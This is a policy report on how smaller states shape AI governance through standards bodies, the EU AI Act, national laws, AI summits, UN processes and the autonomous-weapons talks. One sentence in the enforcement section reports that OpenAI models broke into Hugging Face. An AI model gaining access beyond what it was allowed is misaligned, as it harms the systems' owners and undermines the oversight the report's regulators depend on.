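A test result doesn't oblige a lab to do anything, so a government that wants to create an obligation needs a law. Laws tend to set broad goals, and a technical standard can show companies how to comply by describing an agreed way of doing a task, such as measuring how often a system makes mistakes. Companies are free to ignore a standard unless a law or a contract gives it legal effect. A voluntary code may cover the same topics, but it is a list of commitments that applies only to the companies that sign it.

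In the EU, standards can have legal effects. The European Commission asks Europe's standards bodies for a standard, checks the result against the law and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission explained to the EU's Ombudsman that a company following the standard is then presumed to comply with the law. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models gives developers less protection. Schwab and colleagues note that developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, but that only a published standard creates the presumption. No such standard exists yet for these models.

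### Who runs the international committee

The main international committee on AI standards is SC 42, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run jointly. Its members are national standards bodies rather than governments. Some are private, including the American one, ANSI.

A standard usually starts as a proposal from one of these bodies. If two-thirds of the members voting approve it and at least five promise experts, a working group writes a draft. National bodies then send comments, often over several rounds, and the experts decide how to handle each one. In the final ballot, every voting member has one vote. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of them approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

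According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), the committee had 49 voting members and 26 observers, about a third of them from developing countries. More than 800 experts were working on 61 active projects. The plan also lists 19 leadership posts, which national bodies filled as follows:

| Country | Posts | Responsibilities |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 4 | Chair, committee manager, data, financial systems |
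| Ireland | 4 | Foundational standards, trustworthiness (two posts), financial systems |
| Japan | 3 | Use cases (two posts), health |
| Britain | 2 | Testing |
| China | 1 | Computational methods |
| France, South Africa | 1 each | Language processing |
| Australia, Switzerland | 1 each | Checking conformity with standards |
| Italy | 1 | Functional safety |

Ireland, with a little over five million people, has as many posts as the United States and leads two of the five main working groups. One of those groups is responsible for ISO/IEC 42001, the committee's standard on how an organisation should manage its AI systems. The American posts are more central, though, and include the chair. Wael William Diab has chaired SC 42 since it began, and his term runs until the end of 2027, according to ISO.

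A post is also weak evidence of national influence. A working group's leader is supposed to seek agreement, not promote a country's position. The list gives each person's national body but not their employer. Several American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so an Irish delegation could include their staff.

### What one vote per country is worth

Small states can block a draft at the ballot if they act together. If all 49 members vote, 13 objections are enough, regardless of how many experts Google or Huawei sent to write the draft.

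Smaller countries find it harder to help write the standards. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the international committee on AI standards, has 11 active working groups, counting those it shares with other committees, and a national standards body with two volunteers can't follow its 61 projects. A multinational company can assign staff to several groups and join the delegations of several countries. By the time a draft reaches a ballot, the people who attended the meetings have made most of the choices. SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) lists 34 resolutions and treats a unanimous vote as the default, which suggests that members usually settle their disagreements before voting.

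One vote per country therefore helps a small state more in blocking a standard than in writing one. A small state that wants to influence the wording would do better to choose one project and supply an editor, who keeps the draft and works through the comments. This takes a few years of one specialist's time, which costs little compared with a supercomputer.

The subject matter of the standards limits what a state can gain this way. SC 42 published eight documents in the period covered by its plan, on topics such as data quality, bias, impact assessment and auditor training. None requires frontier models to pass a test for dangerous abilities. Current projects, including one on reporting AI incidents, come closer.

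### Europe's own committee

For its AI Act, the EU relies on a different committee, JTC 21, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. Denmark's standards body provides the secretariat, and *European AI standardization and the AI Act* (Hilding and Fischer, 2024) lists a German chair and a French vice-chair. Participants come from more than 20 countries, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). National bodies run the public consultations and are supposed to send comments that reflect a national consensus. CEN and CENELEC weight the final vote by population, so Germany's vote counts for far more than Malta's.

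Accounts differ on who dominates JTC 21. Euronews (2025) reported that the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found four members each from Microsoft and IBM, at least three from Google and two from Amazon, while civil society made up 9%. The Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. Both could be right, because the questionnaire's total includes several groups besides civil society, and an independent expert may be a consultant with corporate clients.

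Outsiders can't trace a clause in JTC 21's standards back to a small country or a large company because they can't see the drafts or the experts' affiliations. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and a code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's affiliations. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November without finding any, but still called for more openness about how the standards bodies work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

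Smaller organisations have some influence in JTC 21. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group on risk management and quality management. The European Trade Union Confederation leads a group that tries to widen participation. EU grants help pay for their work, which suggests that funding for experts matters at least as much as a formal right to take part.

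Inclusive drafting has been slow. The Commission moved the deadline for the standards from April 2025 to August 2026. In October 2025 the two standards bodies asked JTC 21 to let a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). This may have been necessary, but it favoured countries and companies whose experts were already taking part.

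The EU could have saved time by adopting ISO/IEC 42001, but the Commission judged it unsuitable for the AI Act's rules on quality management. ISO generally treats a risk as anything that could affect an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and rights. World Trade Organization rules encourage governments to base their regulations on international standards, which normally makes a seat on an ISO committee more valuable. In this case, helping to write the international standard gave countries no say over what the EU would accept.

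### How the EU AI Act reaches foreign labs

The AI Act applies to companies that offer AI in Europe, wherever they are based. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and have a copyright policy. The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The developer of such a model must also assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft, report serious incidents, and test it, including by trying to make it misbehave.

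These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A lab with $50 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

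The code of practice explains how developers can meet these duties. By August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed it, while xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese lab signed. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the law and show in some other way that they do.

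The code's effect on its signatories is harder to establish. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that, just before enforcement began, OpenAI described how its safety, security and transparency work matched the code. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all published safety frameworks before the code existed, so they would probably have done much of what it requires anyway. The clearer change is that signatories must now send the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model that carries systemic risk, whereas previously they could choose what to disclose.

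The Act's effect on models outside Europe is disputed. Schwab and colleagues summarise one argument that AI compliance is easy to divide by market, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the full paperwork only for Europe. The opposing argument is that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and keeping a separate, less safe version for other countries would cost too much. The second argument is stronger for safeguards built in during training than for reports and filters, which developers can limit to one region.

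Enforcement has started slowly. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face in July, according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Britain, by contrast, has far more testers but no power to require developers to provide a model.

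### The 2026 delay and American pressure

In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring or medical devices. The rules for stand-alone systems will now apply from December 2027, a 16-month delay, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2028, a one-year delay.

Washington had pressed for weaker rules. The American mission to the EU objected to the draft code of practice in April 2025, and in November Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower steel and aluminium tariffs to changes in Europe's digital laws. In the summer of 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had also asked for a two-year pause. The standards companies needed to comply with the high-risk rules were also unfinished.

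The pattern of the delay suggests that the missing standards did more to cause it than American pressure. The EU delayed the rules that depended on JTC 21's standards, but the duties on frontier labs, most of which are American, became enforceable on the original date. The EU did make one change that helps companies like Meta. It removed the Commission's power to extend a code to companies that had not signed it.

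### What twenty jurisdictions have enacted

Schwab and colleagues' August 2026 study gives the best picture of how other middle powers regulate general-purpose AI. It covers the EU and 19 countries, including Brazil, India, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, chosen to span nine regional groupings. The researchers read laws, guidance, strategies and bills adopted or published by 30 July 2026. They recorded every provision on assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting or monitoring dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded when a completed search found nothing. Outside experts checked the findings for each country.

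The 101 documents contained 382 provisions, but only 85 of these, or 22%, were in binding law. The EU had 26 of the binding provisions, Brazil 18, Britain 12 and South Korea eight. Half of the jurisdictions had no binding provision of their own. Britain's 12 are all in laws on online safety and crime, and none applies to the developer of a general-purpose model, so even that total overstates its control over labs.

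Only the EU and South Korea have economy-wide, binding duties that reach developers of general-purpose models. Of 136 provisions on evaluation, two require a model's developer to evaluate it, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's. The abstract of the study that counted these provisions mentions only the EU, but its detailed results include both. Outside the EU, no developer has a binding duty to report serious AI incidents.

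Governments copy the EU AI Act more often in bills than in enacted laws. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria had all drafted rules with mandatory duties for developers, but none had passed. Experts on Chile told researchers that the government's text closely followed the Act. They said that universities, companies and civil society all opposed the text at hearings, and that the government in office since March 2026 had not supported it. Other countries that borrow from the Act tend to adopt its category of high-risk uses but not its category of powerful general-purpose models.

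The researchers based their four subjects partly on the EU Act, so it is not surprising that the EU has the most complete coverage. They recorded what documents require, not what companies do. They also left out defence and national security, where some governments may have stricter, unpublished rules.

### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026. Japan's 2025 law promotes AI and asks companies to cooperate with the government, but imposes no fines.

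| | EU | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with extra duties | Presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Above 10<sup>26</sup>, if also state of the art and potentially severe in impact | None in binding law |
| Main duties on developers | Test, reduce risks, report incidents | Assess and manage risks | None, except for suppliers to government |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 30 million won (about $20,000) | None |

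South Korea's threshold is the same as California's and ten times the EU's. A model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would face the extra duties in the EU but not in South Korea. According to the estimates Schwab and colleagues used, no company based in South Korea had trained a model above the Korean threshold by July 2026, so in practice the strictest duties fall on foreign labs. That spares the companies in the national model programme, but it also makes the rule easy for American trade officials to attack.

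The Korean fine is too small to influence a frontier lab, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The law may still have some effect, because a company with offices and large customers in Seoul has reasons to avoid a public dispute with the ministry. But the law doesn't list loss of control or help with biological weapons as risks to assess, and it creates no channel for reporting serious incidents.

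Japan relies on guidance and government purchasing. Its 2026 procurement guideline tells ministries to verify a generative AI system before using it, and again after a major update to the underlying model. A lab can avoid these checks by not selling to the government. However, an expert told Schwab and colleagues that Japanese companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". An American lab with few staff in Tokyo may feel less pressure to comply, although its Japanese resellers and partners would pass some of that pressure on.

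### Can a smaller state bind a lab?

Any country can make rules for companies that operate on its territory, and a lab will follow them if complying costs less than leaving the market. If a country requires a test that would cost a lab $50 million a year in staff and delays, and the lab earns $10 million a year there, the lab will probably withdraw and the country will lose the model. Britain is a much larger market, but its government still rejected compulsory tests because it feared that labs would withdraw.

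If the same country asks instead for a copy of the safety report the lab already prepares for the EU, compliance might cost $200,000 a year, and the lab has little reason to leave. A smaller state can therefore bind a frontier lab most easily by requiring something a larger market already requires. The state gets information it would otherwise lack and a legal basis for acting on it, but not much say over what the report contains.

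A state can also regulate the lab's customers. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates expects banks to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. A lab that wants banks as customers has to cooperate, even though the guidance isn't addressed to it. Financial regulators in much smaller countries could do the same, because they already license the banks. However, this works better for checking how a product protects data than for finding out whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

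Most small states gain more from working on a common standard than from writing an entirely separate law. A good editor can affect text that companies in dozens of countries use, whereas a unique national rule gives labs a reason to leave. But this influence depends on others adopting or requiring the standard. ISO/IEC 42001 did not satisfy the EU, and no standard yet exists for frontier models that a small state could write into its own law.

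Belonging to a large market gives a small state more influence than either option. Denmark and Ireland can vote on EU legislation, send experts to JTC 21, and are backed by fines that labs have to take seriously. Switzerland is richer than most EU members and has its own public model, but it has no comparable law and relies on the EU AI Act to influence what labs sell in Europe. Swiss users may get safer models as a result, but the Swiss government has no vote on whether the EU delays or weakens a rule.

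## Hosting summits and chairing UN processes

Switzerland has no vote on the EU's AI rules, but it will host the next global AI summit in Geneva in 2027, as Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* mentions. Hosting gives a state some control over what governments discuss, who takes part and which draft they work from. The draft may matter most, because negotiators tend to argue about the text in front of them. A clause in the first version stays unless somebody objects, while a government that wants to add one has to persuade everybody else.

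### Hosts, chairs and co-facilitators

A summit host chooses the theme and the guests, and its officials usually write the first draft of the declaration. It can also invite companies, which have no seat in most diplomatic negotiations. But it can't make anyone sign, and its authority ends when the summit does, so the next host may choose a different theme.

The political scientist Jonas Tallberg argued in *The Power of the Chair* (2010) that chairs gain influence by controlling the procedure and by learning what each party would actually accept. At the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, two co-chairs choose the main topics and write a summary. Because governments don't have to approve the summary, the co-chairs can write it more easily, but it is also easier to ignore.

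A co-facilitator is an ambassador who leads negotiations on a UN text, usually as one of a pair, with one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The two hold consultations and decide which suggestions go into the next draft. They can also start a "silence procedure", under which a text counts as agreed unless a government objects by a deadline. Any government can still object or ask for a vote. Facilitators are supposed to be neutral, so a state that takes the job gives up some freedom to argue for its own position.

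Hosting a summit or chairing a UN process takes a few good diplomats and little money. Costa Rica, El Salvador and Estonia have all helped to run the UN's AI talks, and each has fewer than seven million people.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Its prime minister, Rishi Sunak, wanted governments to recognise the gravest dangers of frontier AI, and wanted Britain to lead the work on them. He invited China despite objections from some British politicians. All 28 countries present and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but imposed no obligations. Britain got more from AI companies, six of which published their safety policies at its request shortly before the summit.

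South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit in Seoul in May 2024 and added innovation and inclusion to the theme of safety. Ministers from 27 countries, along with the EU, signed a statement promising to work on common thresholds for severe risk before the next summit. China took part in the summit but did not sign the statement.

France hosted the next summit in Paris in February 2025, with India as co-chair. It called the event the AI Action Summit and concentrated on investment and AI in the public interest. About 60 governments and organisations, including China and the EU, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that left out the common thresholds. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Vice-President JD Vance told the audience he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. Britain said the text was too vague about global governance and did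 not deal properly with national security.

France announced its summit themes in 2024, before President Trump returned to office, and safety was already only one topic among several. The change of government in Washington therefore cannot explain the whole shift away from catastrophic risk, but the new US position made it harder for anyone to move safety back to the centre.

India wanted its February 2026 summit in New Delhi to help poorer countries get and use AI. The declaration covered trustworthy AI alongside skills, computing resources, energy and economic growth. More than 80 governments endorsed it, including those of the United States, Britain and China, and no major power publicly refused. Leading companies promised to share anonymised data on how people use their models and to improve testing in more languages. These promises could help users whom American labs tend to neglect,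 but they don't require a company to hold back a dangerous model.

The number of governments supporting the main summit text roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi. Neither text was binding, so the states that joined later did not weaken any obligations. But the series lost its focus on catastrophic harm and its plan for common thresholds.

### The Seoul company commitments

The Seoul hosts also obtained the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are the strongest evidence that a summit host can change what labs do. Sixteen companies signed at first, and four more joined later. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, as well as China's Zhipu, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, France's Mistral and the Emirati company G42.

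Each company promised to decide at what level severe risks from its models would become intolerable, and to explain how it would measure those risks and keep them below that level. If it could not keep a model's risks below that level, it would not develop or deploy the model. It also promised to publish a safety framework describing this by the Paris summit, nine months later.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in March 2025, a month after the deadline. That was 60% of the 20 signatories, even though publishing a framework was the easiest promise to check. Mistral, IBM, Samsung and Zhipu were among those that had not published one. xAI had published only a draft. It said it would publish a final version within three months, but took about six.

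The Seoul summit probably had little effect on the leading labs. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, and Google published its own a few days before the summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are better evidence of an effect, because they published theirs around the time of the Paris summit, which is hard to explain without the deadline.

The Seoul commitments also named nobody to settle disputes over whether a company had kept them, and each company sets its own thresholds. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but did not publish the model's safety report until weeks later. Sixty British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its commitments, which Google denied.

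Companies can therefore revise their frameworks when they become inconvenient. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the option to relax some requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train a more dangerous model unless it could guarantee adequate protections in advance.

The requirement to have a safety framework has lasted better than the promises companies made in their frameworks. California's frontier AI law requires large developers to publish a framework, and signatories of the EU's code must send theirs to the AI Office. The Seoul commitments had already made frameworks common before either requirement took effect. Those commitments changed what several companies disclose, but no company is known to have withheld a model because of them. Switzerland could test them further by asking every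 company that signed them to report in Geneva on which thresholds its models have reached and what it did next.

### How the UN drafted resolution 79/325

Costa Rica and Spain had a narrower task than the summit hosts. UN members had already agreed, in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, to create a scientific panel on AI and start a dialogue on governing it. The co-facilitators, Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and Héctor José Gómez Hernández of Spain, had to get agreement on how the panel and the dialogue would work.

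They began with an outline, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), and then issued five drafts. The International Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reproduced most of the first, or "zero", draft in its response (ICC, 2025). CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* summarises the second draft. The last three drafts share a title, and the one cited here, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), is the second revision.

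| Text (2025) | How the panel would work | Planned political result | Military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | 20 experts named by the Secretary-General, with 40 advisers elected by the Assembly | Co-chairs' summary | No exclusion in the operative paragraphs |
| First revision, 15 May | 40 members, chosen by a committee of 20 | Declaration adopted by the Assembly | No known exclusion |
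| Second revision, 4 June | 40 members, proposed by the Secretary-General and appointed by the Assembly | Chapter in a review of the Compact | Preamble places the Compact in the "non-military domain" |
| Third revision, 24 June | Same, with at most two members per nationality | Assembly resolution on AI governance | Resolution does not cover military development or use |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | Same, with at most two members per affiliation | Negotiated declaration | Panel and Dialogue both limited to non-military AI |
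| Adopted text, 26 August | Same, with at most two per nationality or affiliation | "Common understandings" | Same as the fourth revision |

The panel lost some of its independence from governments' timetables. The outline had called for it to scan for future developments and give early warnings about fast-moving technology, and the zero draft had also listed AI's "capabilities" among the things to assess. The adopted text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), calls for one annual "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary of existing research on opportunities, risks and impacts. The panel can add thematic briefs, but its mandate does not give it access to unreleased models. A government without its own testers would have gained more from early warnings than from a yearly review.

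The chamber of commerce had asked for the panel to stick to existing research, and governments adopted that limit. Business lobbying may not have caused the change, since governments already had a familiar model in the UN's climate panel, which also reviews existing research.

Other changes made the panel more credible. The third revision required candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, which the second had only encouraged. The limit on members from one country also makes it harder for the United States or China to fill the panel with its own experts.

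### What developing countries won

The clearest influence on the text came from the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries. In mid-June the group said it could not support the second revision, according to Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025). The group wanted more help for developing countries with their AI policies and laws, and a stronger role for governments.

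The second revision of the United Nations draft mentioned developing countries' lack of capacity only as "capacity gaps". The third, published a week after that report, expanded this item to cover access to AI applications, high-performance computing and skills. It also added a paragraph on help from UN agencies and raised the planned political outcome to a full Assembly resolution. The text moved toward the group's position after the group withheld its support, which is strong evidence of influence.

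When the Assembly adopted the text, the Group of 77 and China (2025) said that Kenya had negotiated on its behalf for eight months. That was an important role for a country without a frontier lab. But the bloc also speaks for China, so small and middle powers cannot take all the credit.

The group kept the language on capacity but got little that was enforceable. Under the third revision, the work of the panel and the Dialogue "shall contribute" to capacity-building with UN agencies. The adopted text only encourages the agencies to consider that work. It creates no new fund and asks the Secretary-General to support both bodies "within existing resources and mandates".

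The group had also wanted a clear result from the Dialogue. The planned resolution became a declaration in the fourth revision, which Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) circulated on 17 July and placed under silence procedure until 1 p.m. the next day. The text adopted almost six weeks later reduced the declaration to "common understandings", which the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will try to reach through consultations. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* calls this the most significant change from the fourth revision and says the idea of a resolution had been contentious.

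Governments did most of this work behind closed doors. Over eight months, academics, companies and campaigners got only two sessions of a couple of hours each, according to *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger Over Inclusion* (Rahimi-Midani, 2025).

Costa Rica and Spain got every government to accept a text, which was not guaranteed, but few of the distinctive ideas in their early drafts survived. The final text omitted the separate advisory committee and a "Plenary on AI" that would have met twice a year. The two countries' main contribution was probably to find out what everyone could accept, and there is no public sign that they pushed the text towards a national goal of their own.

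### The exclusion of military AI

The exclusion of military AI broadened over three drafts. In June the preamble only described the Compact as non-military. The third revision said that the resolution did not "touch" military development or use, and the United Nations draft of July extended the exclusion to everything the panel and the Dialogue do.

The published drafts don't show who asked for the panel of independent scientists to be limited to non-military systems. A US-sponsored resolution on safe AI had set the same limit in March 2024. Military powers had an obvious interest in keeping the panel from studying their weapons. Some smaller states may have accepted the limit to save the rest of the text, or because the UN deals with autonomous weapons in separate votes.

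The limit is awkward for AI security because criminals, companies and armies can use the same model. The panel can review research on how well models find software flaws, but not research on how armies use that ability. Global Partners Digital feared that the limit could exclude many dual-use systems. Secretary-General António Guterres made a similar point when he opened the first Dialogue, saying that AI "does not respect that line", according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Setting the Scene*.

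### The vote on the scientific panel

The consensus on the resolution lasted less than six months. When the Assembly met in February 2026 to appoint the panel's 40 members, the United States asked for a recorded vote. Its representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

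The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in opposing it. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members recorded no vote. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to an expert whom Russia had nominated. The EU, Britain, South Korea and Canada spoke in favour of the panel or endorsed a statement welcoming it, so close American partners were willing to disagree publicly with the United States.

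The United States could not stop the appointments because no state has a veto in the General Assembly. The disagreement had been visible since the Dialogue's launch in September 2025, when the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. A majority can create a panel over such objections, but it can't make American companies share their test results with the panel.

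### The Geneva Dialogue

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, co-chaired by Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. They prepared for it with six months of consultations. Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* describes how they also invited other governments and outside groups to help chair the thematic discussions. López said many states had been eager "to finally have a say", according to the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

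According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, 163 national delegations attended the meeting, with more than 60 ministers. That is fewer than the 193 UN members that officials often said were at the table, but far more than at any of the AI summits. Tanner and colleagues report that the United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

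Safe, secure and trustworthy AI was one of four themes. In his speech, Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of checking their risks. He also called for a pledge on child safety and said he would soon propose a global fund for AI skills, data and computing power.

UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the four areas of emerging agreement identified in the co-chairs' summary. These are that AI has great promise if countries can build capacity as well as get access; that gaps in computing, data and skills need investment; that AI must respect human rights and protect children; and that no government or company can govern AI alone. They do not include common baselines for frontier models or loss of human control. A chair can put a subject on the programme, but an honest summary has to reflect what delegations supported.

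### Why governments put capacity first

The consultations before the Dialogue help explain this result. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first in the written submissions, while most other groups chose safety. In more than 500 submissions, contributors also asked for the process to continue, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026).

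The ranking groups small states with large ones, and the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, does not say how many governments replied. Participation was also voluntary, so the submissions are not a survey of world opinion. Still, the ranking matches the position in 2025 of the Group of 77 and China, which named capacity-building "first and foremost" among its priorities and did not list the safety of frontier models.

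A government without a frontier lab has good reasons for this order of priorities. It can use a training programme or a computing grant straight away, but has little hope of making a company in California delay a model. Some capacity also improves safety, as when a health ministry learns to test a chatbot before its clinics use it.

But the order has a drawback for anyone who wants stricter rules on frontier AI, because a great power can win these governments' support with training, cheap computing and open-weight models without accepting any limit on its own labs. At the February vote, China urged the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", and the organisation it is setting up in Shanghai promises much the same. Small states could also make their support depend on safety tests, but there is no sign that many want to.

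### The Forum of Small States and its playbook

The 108 members of the Forum of Small States don't act as a bloc. They use the forum to compare notes, and negotiate through other groups, such as the EU and the Group of 77. If they all voted together, they could pass an ordinary UN General Assembly resolution, but not one that needs a two-thirds majority.

The forum added a digital branch in October 2022. Singapore then asked members what they found difficult about AI, and worked with Rwanda to compile the answers and some national examples. IMDA, a Singaporean government agency, published the resulting *AI Playbook for Small States* in 2024, on the same day that the UN adopted the Global Digital Compact. The playbook credits 24 countries, including Costa Rica and Estonia, with feedback, examples or other support.

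Members reported limited money and other resources, small domestic markets, limited access to data, and a shortage of skilled people. They asked for help with using AI, governing it safely and dealing with its social effects. Most of the early examples are practical. Estonia trains a tenth of its public employees each year, while Papua New Guinea plans to begin with land management.

The playbook is advice from small states to one another, so it puts no pressure on frontier labs. It may do more for security at home, since an official who has seen how Estonia trains its managers can ask better questions when buying an AI system. The members also worried that global talks might ignore their circumstances. Slovakia gives another reason to chair such talks in its contribution, where it says that building consensus increases small states' "visibility and relevance". A government that mainly wants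 visibility can get it from a successful meeting even if the agreed text changes nothing.

### Universal membership and weak powers

The case for the UN is that it includes countries left out elsewhere. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), of New York University, report in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that 118 countries are excluded from existing international initiatives on AI governance. Groups such as the G7 can agree on technical rules faster, but the excluded countries would have no part in writing them. Camelli and de Mooij see the Dialogue as a chance for smaller states to shape norms, but warn that these states may have to negotiate with companies that know far more about the technology.

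Universal membership has weakened the UN's texts, as the retreat from a resolution to "common understandings" illustrates. The Assembly can avoid this by voting, but then the United States may stay outside. For rules on dangerous models, that would be a much bigger problem than losing most other members, because the United States has most of the frontier labs.

The Dialogue also meets for only up to two days a year, does not negotiate treaties and received no new funds from the UN's regular budget. Camelli and de Mooij wanted its first two meetings to prepare a roadmap, including a common framework for evaluating frontier models. The mandate does not prevent governments from agreeing on such a framework, but the first meeting's areas of agreement did not include one.

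The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, and no later meeting has a mandate yet. The panel's scientists serve until February 2029, so they could still be serving after the Dialogue they are supposed to report to has ended. The Assembly can decide whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue when it reviews the Compact in the session that opens in September 2027.

In Geneva, Guterres requested common baselines for frontier systems, which go far beyond the next co-chairs' task under resolution 79/325. Governments took eight months to agree on a two-day meeting and a panel without powers, and the United States turned against both soon afterwards. Guterres's term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to give somebody a mandate to write the first draft of the baselines.

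## Rules for military AI and autonomous weapons

The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue cannot take up military AI, so governments discuss it in two other sets of talks, one of which concerns autonomous weapons. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of a UN expert group in Geneva, defines these as systems that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. A weapon still counts if a person described the target beforehand. By this definition, a drone that searches a valley for tanks and strikes any it finds is autonomous, but a missile that flies to coordinates an officer chose is not.

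Military AI is much broader than autonomous weapons and includes software for sorting intelligence, planning supplies, defending networks and recommending targets. A program that recommends targets is not an autonomous weapon if an officer approves every strike, even if the officer spends only a few seconds on each decision.

Governments negotiate on autonomous weapons and military AI separately, partly because the two call for different kinds of rules. A treaty can ban or restrict a weapon, but few governments would want to ban software that plans fuel deliveries. The talks on military AI therefore concentrate on how armies should test and supervise the AI they use. Keeping the weapons talks narrow also gives them a better chance of producing a treaty. But separate talks leave software that advises commanders under voluntary principles only. Armies have already used such software in Ukraine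 and Gaza, according to *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (Ariga, 2026).

### The consensus rule in Geneva

The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 members. Members can add protocols to it, each on one kind of weapon, such as blinding lasers. They adopted the most recent one in 2003. They decide by consensus, so any one state can block a decision.

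The members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In 2023 they asked a group of governmental experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", leaving open whether the instrument would be law or advice. Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the group from 2024 to 2026. He combined states' proposals into a "rolling text" and revised it after each round of comments, during 30 days of formal meetings.

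Support for negotiating on the basis of his text grew steadily. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, reported that by August 2026 more than 70 states had said they were ready to do so, including 66 members of the convention. Austria argued that without shared legal rules, each country would interpret its existing duties differently.

Russia, the United States and Israel opposed binding rules. Russia said at a meeting in September 2026 that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons, that autonomy could reduce harm, and that each state should decide how to keep humans in control. The American position is similar. The argument that existing law covers these weapons has some merit,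 since an indiscriminate weapon is illegal whether or not it uses AI. But if each state decides for itself how much control is enough, outsiders have no agreed standard for judging whether it has met that requirement.

China took a position between the two camps. It supported developing rules within the convention, but only by consensus. Britain also wanted to keep the talks within the convention, and it emphasised legal, military and technical expertise rather than a treaty.

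### What the experts kept and what they deleted

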